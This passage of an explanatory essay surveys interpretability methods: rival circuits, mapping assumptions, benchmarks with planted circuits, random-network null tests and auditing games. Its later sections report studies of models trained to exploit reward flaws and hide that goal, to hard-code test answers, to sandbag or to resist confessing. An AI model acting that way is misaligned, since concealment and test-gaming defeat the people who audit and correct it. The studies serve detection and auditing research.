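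The counts probably rose with network size because larger networks have more spare neurons. A network that has to compute several gates with the same neurons has fewer to spare, and the counts fell as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. Language models are vastly larger than these networks but also have vastly more to compute, and the toy results don't show which effect is stronger in them.

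The researchers also tested one larger network, which classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones. It had hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and the output. They could enumerate circuits only in this narrow last part, where they found 3,209. Any valid circuit in the earlier part can connect to any of these, so if the earlier part has a valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The argument is sound, but it relies on the network ending in a part as small as the toy networks. It is still unknown whether a large language model has thousands of equally good circuits for one task. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

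### When the mapping does the work

An interchange intervention requires a mapping that specifies which activations stand for which variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that almost any algorithm can be aligned with almost any network if nothing restricts this mapping.

Suppose a network computes exclusive-or, one layer's activations are different for each of the four inputs, and someone wants to show that the network computes "A and not B" and "B and not A". An unrestricted mapping can be a lookup table that lists the values these two variables should have for each activation pattern, such as 1 and 0 when A is 1 and B is 0. When an intervention sets the variables to a new combination of values, the table supplies any activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the formula predicts, so every intervention succeeds. A different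 table would do equally well for "A or B" and "A and B", so a perfect score gives no evidence about which formula the network uses.

Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only linear mappings, which read a variable from a weighted sum of activations. If a layer only copies A and B, a flexible mapping can calculate their exclusive-or from the copies, which makes it look as if the layer already contained it. A linear mapping can't do this, because its weighted sums for (0,1) and (1,0) would both have to exceed some cutoff while those for (0,0) and (1,1) did not. The two pairs of sums have the same total, so if both sums in the first pair exceed the cutoff, at least one in the second must too.

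Restricting the test to linear mappings works only if networks encode the variables linearly. If a network stores a variable in a curved arrangement of activations, a linear mapping will miss it and the experimenter may wrongly reject the right algorithm. If the experimenter allows a more flexible mapping to find the variable, the test may succeed more because of the mapping than because of the network. An interchange test therefore supports an explanation only together with an assumption about how the network encodes information, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

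Experimenters can test a mapping on inputs that weren't used to build it. A pure lookup table would fail this test, but a mapping flexible enough to learn the whole algorithm would pass. They can also test the same mapping on a network that can't contain the algorithm. Some of the chess evidence avoids this problem because Jenner and his colleagues copied all the activations at a square without fitting any mapping, but this made their conclusion vaguer.

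### What intractability does and doesn't rule out

Even if only one explanation could pass, finding it might take too long. Checking every subset of 40 connections at a million subsets a second takes about 13 days, and with 60 connections it takes over 36,000 years. Cleverer methods avoid exhaustive search in many other problems, so these numbers alone don't prove that circuit-finding is hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham did prove it for many versions of the problem, in *The computational complexity of circuit discovery for inner interpretability* (2024). A problem is intractable in this sense if no method can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as the cases grow. (Such proofs normally rest on conjectures that nearly all computer scientists accept.)

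"Every case" includes networks built to be as difficult as possible. Training may seldom produce anything like them, just as most finite-state machines are far easier to identify than the worst ones. An answer can also exist even when it is hard to find. Researchers search large networks with shortcuts that give no guarantee, but they can still test a circuit found that way by intervening on the network.

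Researchers who find a circuit usually can't claim that no smaller or better one exists. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour is much harder than testing whether one suspected component matters, which may take a single experiment. Someone who wants to explain a performance gain often needs to know only whether a particular component matters.

### Explanations that only have to work

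One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people change its behaviour. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's equations to describe the same mechanical system. Méloux and colleagues point out that the two make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities.

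They also describe a dispute in which one side drew on the pragmatic view. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had warned in 2023 that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, one the network doesn't normally use. The output then changes as expected even though the explanation is wrong about how the network normally produces it. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that explanations found by their method can still be used to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour. Both sides can be right, because they want different things from an explanation.

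The pragmatic reply is often enough for someone who wants to steer a model. It is less satisfactory for explaining a gain, because people usually want to know whether the gain will carry over to new problems. Two explanations, such as a learned method and retrieval, may predict the same results on every problem tested but different results on new kinds of problems.

However, the surviving explanations may all imply the same answer to the question that matters. In the second exclusive-or network, all four formulas involve working out whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. Someone asking only whether the network uses those two facts could answer yes without choosing among the 12 locations. Investigators of a reasoning model might likewise find five candidate circuits for checking an intermediate result. If all five are present in the newer model and absent from the older one,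 not knowing which is right hardly affects the explanation of the gain.

Another remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. It is also unclear why an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron than a quite different one. The researchers think it more promising to require that an explanation account for the network's whole state, and that it justify leaving out any component by showing that the component has no effect.

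### Grouping explanations that amount to the same thing

If many of the remaining explanations differ only in notation, researchers could count them as one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. They then test whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

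The method makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question, so each variant should keep the original's interpretation. It then checks whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other model. If the two models work in the same way, each comparison should be like a coin toss. The score is

1 − |s/n − 1|,

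where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is how often a model was closer to its own variant. With 100 rounds, 100 such results out of 200 give a score of 1, and 190 give a score of 0.1.

They first tried it on models they had written by hand, so they knew how each one worked. The models had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list and two counted to find duplicates, and each had 100 variants. Models with the same interpretation scored high. Comparisons between different ways of sorting scored 0.43 on average, while comparisons between sorting and counting scored 0.01. The score can therefore reflect partial similarity, which a yes-or-no answer would miss.

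The next test used two families of open language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found that each family has its own circuit for this task. The scores were consistent with that finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one that works the same way.

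Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by altering components outside the circuits that earlier studies had found. But if a language model has many perfect circuits, as the toy networks did, which components are safe to alter depends on which circuit one starts with. The method also compares activations using only linear translations from one model to another, so it relies on the kind of assumption about encoding that Sutter and colleagues discuss.

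Applying the method to a model before and after reasoning training may not show whether the training added a new procedure or elicited an existing one. A low score might suggest a new procedure and a high score elicitation, but the newer model starts from the older one's weights, so their activations may stay similar even if the newer one has learned to use them differently. Before interpreting the score, a researcher would have to check that it falls when further training adds a known procedure.

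### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, take another approach by being stricter about what each experiment establishes. Their most useful distinction is between causal relevance and causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and the same change in behaviour can be consistent with several roles.

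Suppose that removing a component makes a model get 36 + 59 wrong. The component might hold the last digit of the answer or its rough size, or it might carry no information about the answer and only keep the activations in later layers within their normal range. Removal alone can't tell these explanations apart. A better experiment replaces the component's activations with those from an addition problem whose answer ends in 8. If the component holds the last digit, the model's answer should now end in 8. If it holds the rough size, the model's answer should move towards the answer to the other problem. If it only keeps activations in range, the model's answer should stay at 95. Anthropic ran this stronger kind of experiment when it swapped one addition feature for another in Claude.

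Hu and colleagues use examples from neuroscience to show how removing a component can mislead. When experimenters suddenly silence a brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing suffers at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing disrupted other regions, which made the silenced one look more essential to singing than it is. Removal can also mislead in neural networks, because later components partly compensate for a missing attention head, by an amount that varies with the input.

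Combining interventions can also show how components depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both sides of a region in its motor cortex show preparatory activity. Each side might sustain its own activity, serve as a backup for the other, or need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Either side can therefore keep the plan and restore it to the other, which would have been unclear if the researchers had silenced only one side.

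The paper also recommends repeating an analysis across training runs and levels of description to see what stays the same. In some language models, the algorithm stays fairly constant while the components that carry it out change. There may then be only one explanation at the level of the algorithm but several at the level of neurons. This would make the 12 locations in the exclusive-or network less of a problem, though it wouldn't show which of the formulas is right.

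The paper doesn't measure how many rival explanations these recommendations eliminate. The toy networks would be a good place to measure this. The interchange test that Méloux and his colleagues used checks only the final output, whereas the stricter approach would also check which intermediate values change and which stay the same. An explanation that predicts the right output through different intermediate steps from the network's should then fail.

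### Cammarata's claim that networks are already readable

Rival explanations would be easier to tell apart if researchers could agree on what individual neurons do, but for several years many thought this was hopeless for most neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) described how networks often represent unrelated concepts in one neuron, and proposed that this happens because a network has more features to store than it has neurons. Features that seldom occur together can share a neuron without much interference.

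On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to spread the older view. His best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks it detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He thinks most neurons with apparently mixed meanings grew by branching out from one idea. For example, a neuron in a language model that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

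Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's figures from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model: about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A pole is presumably one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative.) In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have one main meaning.

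Mowshowitz warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the figures concern different models. Even for GPT-2 XL, the standard may have changed along with the tools. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026), South African experts say the findings are unverified. Cammarata himself calls his account a working hypothesis, and a technical paper was still to come when IBTimes UK wrote about the essay.

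Nanda's objection resembles the problem with flexible mappings. Someone who can choose any description after seeing what activates a neuron can probably find something that cats and cars have in common. The description becomes evidence when it leads to a risky prediction. Cammarata gives a fairly good example of this. A neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. To do this systematically, researchers would fix the description of each neuron first, then have other people test it on new inputs, including ones that should leave the neuron inactive.

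Even an accurate label would describe what a neuron responds to, not its causal role. Nanda worries that a neuron that responds to pointed objects could take part in something quite different when another neuron is also active, so labels for every neuron might still give an incomplete picture.

Cammarata expects the labels to constrain one another, as the answers in a crossword do, so that understanding a network gets easier as more of it is labelled. He also expects larger models to have more specialised neurons that are easier to recognise. In the exclusive-or networks, by contrast, the number of acceptable explanations rose steeply with network size. The two claims don't strictly conflict, since a network could have clearly labelled neurons and still allow many accounts of how they work together. Two teams could test the crossword idea by independently explaining the same behaviour in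 the same open model, then predicting the results of interventions that neither had tried. If their circuits differed but their predictions agreed, the remaining ambiguity might not matter much. If the predictions differed, running the interventions would show which circuits to discard.

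## Tests on networks whose mechanism is already known

Disputes over neuron labels and rival circuits are hard to settle because nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary network. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing their methods on networks they have built with a known mechanism. A method for revealing mechanisms should find one that was deliberately built in, and should not find one in a network that lacks any.

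Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a newer model checks its intermediate results, and a method for detecting such checks gives a positive result. If the method detects 90% of real checks but also gives a false positive in half of the networks without them, the probability rises only to about 64%. If the false positive rate is 5%, the probability rises to about 95%. Testing the method only on networks with planted checks would miss this difference, because false positives occur in networks without them.

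### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, made networks without training them. Their software takes a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and works out weights that carry the program out. One example calculates, at each position in a string, what share of the letters so far are x. For "xacx" the outputs should be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it roughly as follows:

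1. List the program's operations and which ones depend on which.
2. Work out the values that each operation could produce.
3. Turn each operation on a single position into an MLP, and each operation that combines positions into an attention head, using ready-made designs.
4. Arrange these parts in layers, so that every result is available before another part needs it.
5. Reserve separate activations for each intermediate result, and write out the weights.

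In the compiled network, an MLP marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks so far. A researcher can check whether a probe finds the marks, or whether a circuit-finding method selects only that MLP and that head. Lindner and colleagues suggested using compiled networks this way in later work.

Compiled networks look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share an activation. A method could do well on these tests just by picking out whatever isn't zero, which would be useless in a language model.

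### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks with a known circuit and realistic weights. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new network, then trained the network with penalties for three kinds of error:

- The network gives the wrong answer.
- The experimenter copies an assigned component's activations from another input, and the answer differs from what the program would give after the same swap.
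- The experimenter does this to an unassigned component, and the answer changes at all.

They added the third penalty to an existing method. Without it, a network meant to compute 3x + 2 might do part of the calculation in the assigned component and the rest in a spare one. It would give the right answers, but the intended circuit wouldn't be the whole mechanism.

They produced 86 such networks, 85 from Tracr programs and one for completing sentences about John and Mary. They tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of them. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to find which ones matter, beat three of the others. It did about as well as a version of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each intervention instead of carrying it out. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks hadn't shown a clear difference between ACDC and a method called subnetwork probing. With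 planted circuits, a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score from subnetwork probing about 74% of the time.

The simplest form of attribution patching did poorly, possibly because of how the circuits were planted. The method relies on gradients, and the training had left the networks with very small ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on networks this small won't give faithful results on the largest language models. That seems too strong if the way a circuit was planted can make a method fail.

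The planted circuits may also be slightly incomplete. When the researchers replaced a component's activations with their average, only components in the planted circuit affected the output, but when they set activations to zero, some components outside it did too. The other explanation is that setting activations to zero is an unreliable test, as many researchers already believe.

### Matching the behaviour and finding the circuit

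The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) uses mostly ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues therefore measured how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour, for circuits that keep from 0.1% to all of the connections. They also trained one network with a planted circuit for the John and Mary task, so that proposed circuits can be compared directly with the known one.

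In the table, the score for the planted circuit is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so guessing should give about 0.5. The score for GPT-2 measures the mismatch between circuit and network on the same task, so lower is better.

| Method | Planted circuit | Mismatch in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching in several small steps (activations version) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
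| Attribution patching, with average activations as the replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, with activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes, which involve no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Actually patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Actually patching each connection gave the closest match in GPT-2, so someone who had seen only those results would have chosen this method with confidence. Yet it ranked the planted connections worse than random scores did. The researchers suggest this may be because the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when several are removed together. They tested only one planted network, so the result could also be a fluke.

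The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can locate a variable inside a network, and its results show why it helps to know the mechanism in advance. One hypothesis was that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so if the hypothesis is right, copying the activations for "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The method that did best across the benchmark, which uses the hypothesis to learn where to look for the variable, produced the predicted answer at most 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma 2 2B.

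These figures could mean that the method failed to find the carry, or that the models do not carry at all, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to combine an estimate with a last digit. Running the same experiment on a network with a planted carry would help show which is more likely. Mueller and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than raw neurons for locating variables, although many researchers use the features for that purpose.

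### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. When they analysed the scans with the standard method of the time, parts of its brain appeared to respond. The method tested many spots without correcting for their number. At a 5% error rate, about 500 of 10,000 spots will seem to respond by chance.

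*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Maps of the pixels that supposedly drove an image model's decision can still look sensible after someone randomises the model's weights. Probes recover information from random networks with high accuracy, and exhaustive searches have found circuits in random toy networks as well.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, provide one of the most detailed cases. They made randomised copies of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained sparse autoencoders on the originals and the copies. A larger language model then described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and used the description to predict where else the feature was active. In the largest model, the descriptions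 worked about as well for the randomised copies as for the trained network. When the researchers fed the trained network noise in place of consistent token inputs, the scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect that there is nothing to describe.

Descriptions of a random network's features can be accurate, because the network still transforms each token in a fixed way. If a feature responds only to "dog", the label "dog" is correct, but it describes the input rather than anything the network learned. Features of the randomised networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the usual scores don't measure this difference. Cammarata's audit of neurons in Qwen3-32B would be more convincing if it included the same audit of a randomised copy.

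*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. They would report how much it varies with the data, and give all the candidates if several fit equally well. They would also test it against a null hypothesis, such as the claim that a random network of the same design would yield an equally good explanation:

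1. Apply the method to the real network and record the score.
2. Apply it in the same way to B randomised networks.
3. Count how many of them score at least as high as the real one, and call this number m.
4. Calculate p = (1 + m)/(B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If 3 of 100 match it, p is 4/101, or about 0.040. A small p means that a random network would rarely give a result this good.

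The paper applied this test to probes that read whether a film review is positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. In another small model, a probe that estimated the location of named places already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude before the first layer. A probe on the output of randomised layers still accounted for about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did better than that, so the model does learn something about geography, but much less than it would seem if their scores were compared with zero.

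The paper calls this "a low bar". Passing it shows that a result depends on training, but not that the explanation is right. The appropriate null hypothesis also depends on the question. Jenner and his colleagues compared their chess probes with a random network, which suits the question of whether Leela had learned to look ahead. For a question about a performance gain, an earlier checkpoint is a better comparison, and the paper lists partly trained checkpoints among the options.

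### When the investigator doesn't know what to look for

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another has to find it without being told what it is. This tests the investigators as well as their methods. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the objective.

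People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The investigator had ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

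| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuation of raw text outside the chat format, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Messages that the target model wrote in the user's place, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Control of the first words of each reply, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Replies from the model with its activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

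The three most successful tools didn't involve looking inside the network, but they require more than an ordinary account because chat interfaces don't usually offer them. The second model also accounted for most of their advantage. When the investigator had to think of its own prompts, the same three tools were no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models given the stronger training.

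The investigator didn't always use good evidence. One model under study cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. Its features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. The low scores for internal tools therefore partly reflect the limits of a small model as an investigator, and a better one might use them more effectively.

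Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark's success rates don't measure false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) included a Llama model with no planted behaviour. An auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 50 of the model's answers and had to describe its hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly found no quirk only 8% of the time. It usually reported an invented goal of maximising user engagement. With two other prompts, the auditor was right about half the time.

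Human investigators make this mistake too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a team looked for models that hid their abilities. The team classified only one of five models correctly and suspected all three harmless ones. Even when allowed to train the models, it got only two right.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra audits medical prediction models by sending inputs and reading outputs. Some are flawed and some are clean, so the researchers can count both kinds of error. They put each flaw in the software between the auditor and the model, leaving the model itself unchanged. They also recorded every call and looked for attempts to inspect the software instead of querying it, because a capable auditor might find the flaw in a way that no customer could.

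### How far planted mechanisms resemble natural ones

Planted mechanisms may be unusually easy to find. Each InterpBench network performs a single task, while a language model performs many with the same weights. The AuditBench models were made by narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small part of a network's activations in ways researchers can often interpret. Behaviours that develop gradually in ordinary training may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

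The training method used to plant a behaviour can also matter more than the tool used to find it. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in medical models. Auditors who could only query the models found the racial biases most often and the age biases least often. Their success correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily a model put its bias into words, so such a test may partly measure this tendency.

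Other planted mechanisms may be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained against disclosure, but few developers would deliberately train a product to hide an ordinary mechanism, such as how it does arithmetic. InterpBench's small gradients are another artificial obstacle. The success rate on planted mechanisms could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on ordinary networks, and nobody can correct for the difference without knowing its direction.

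These collections also contain planted circuits and behaviours, but no planted causes of a higher score. Yue and his colleagues came closer to testing such a cause when they applied pass@k to a distilled model, because they knew where its gain came from. A fuller test would raise the scores of several copies of one open model, each in a different way, such as teaching it a new procedure, leaking the test answers to it or allowing it more tokens. Investigators would then have to identify the cause of each gain without knowing which copy was which. The set would include an unchanged copy to catch false alarms.
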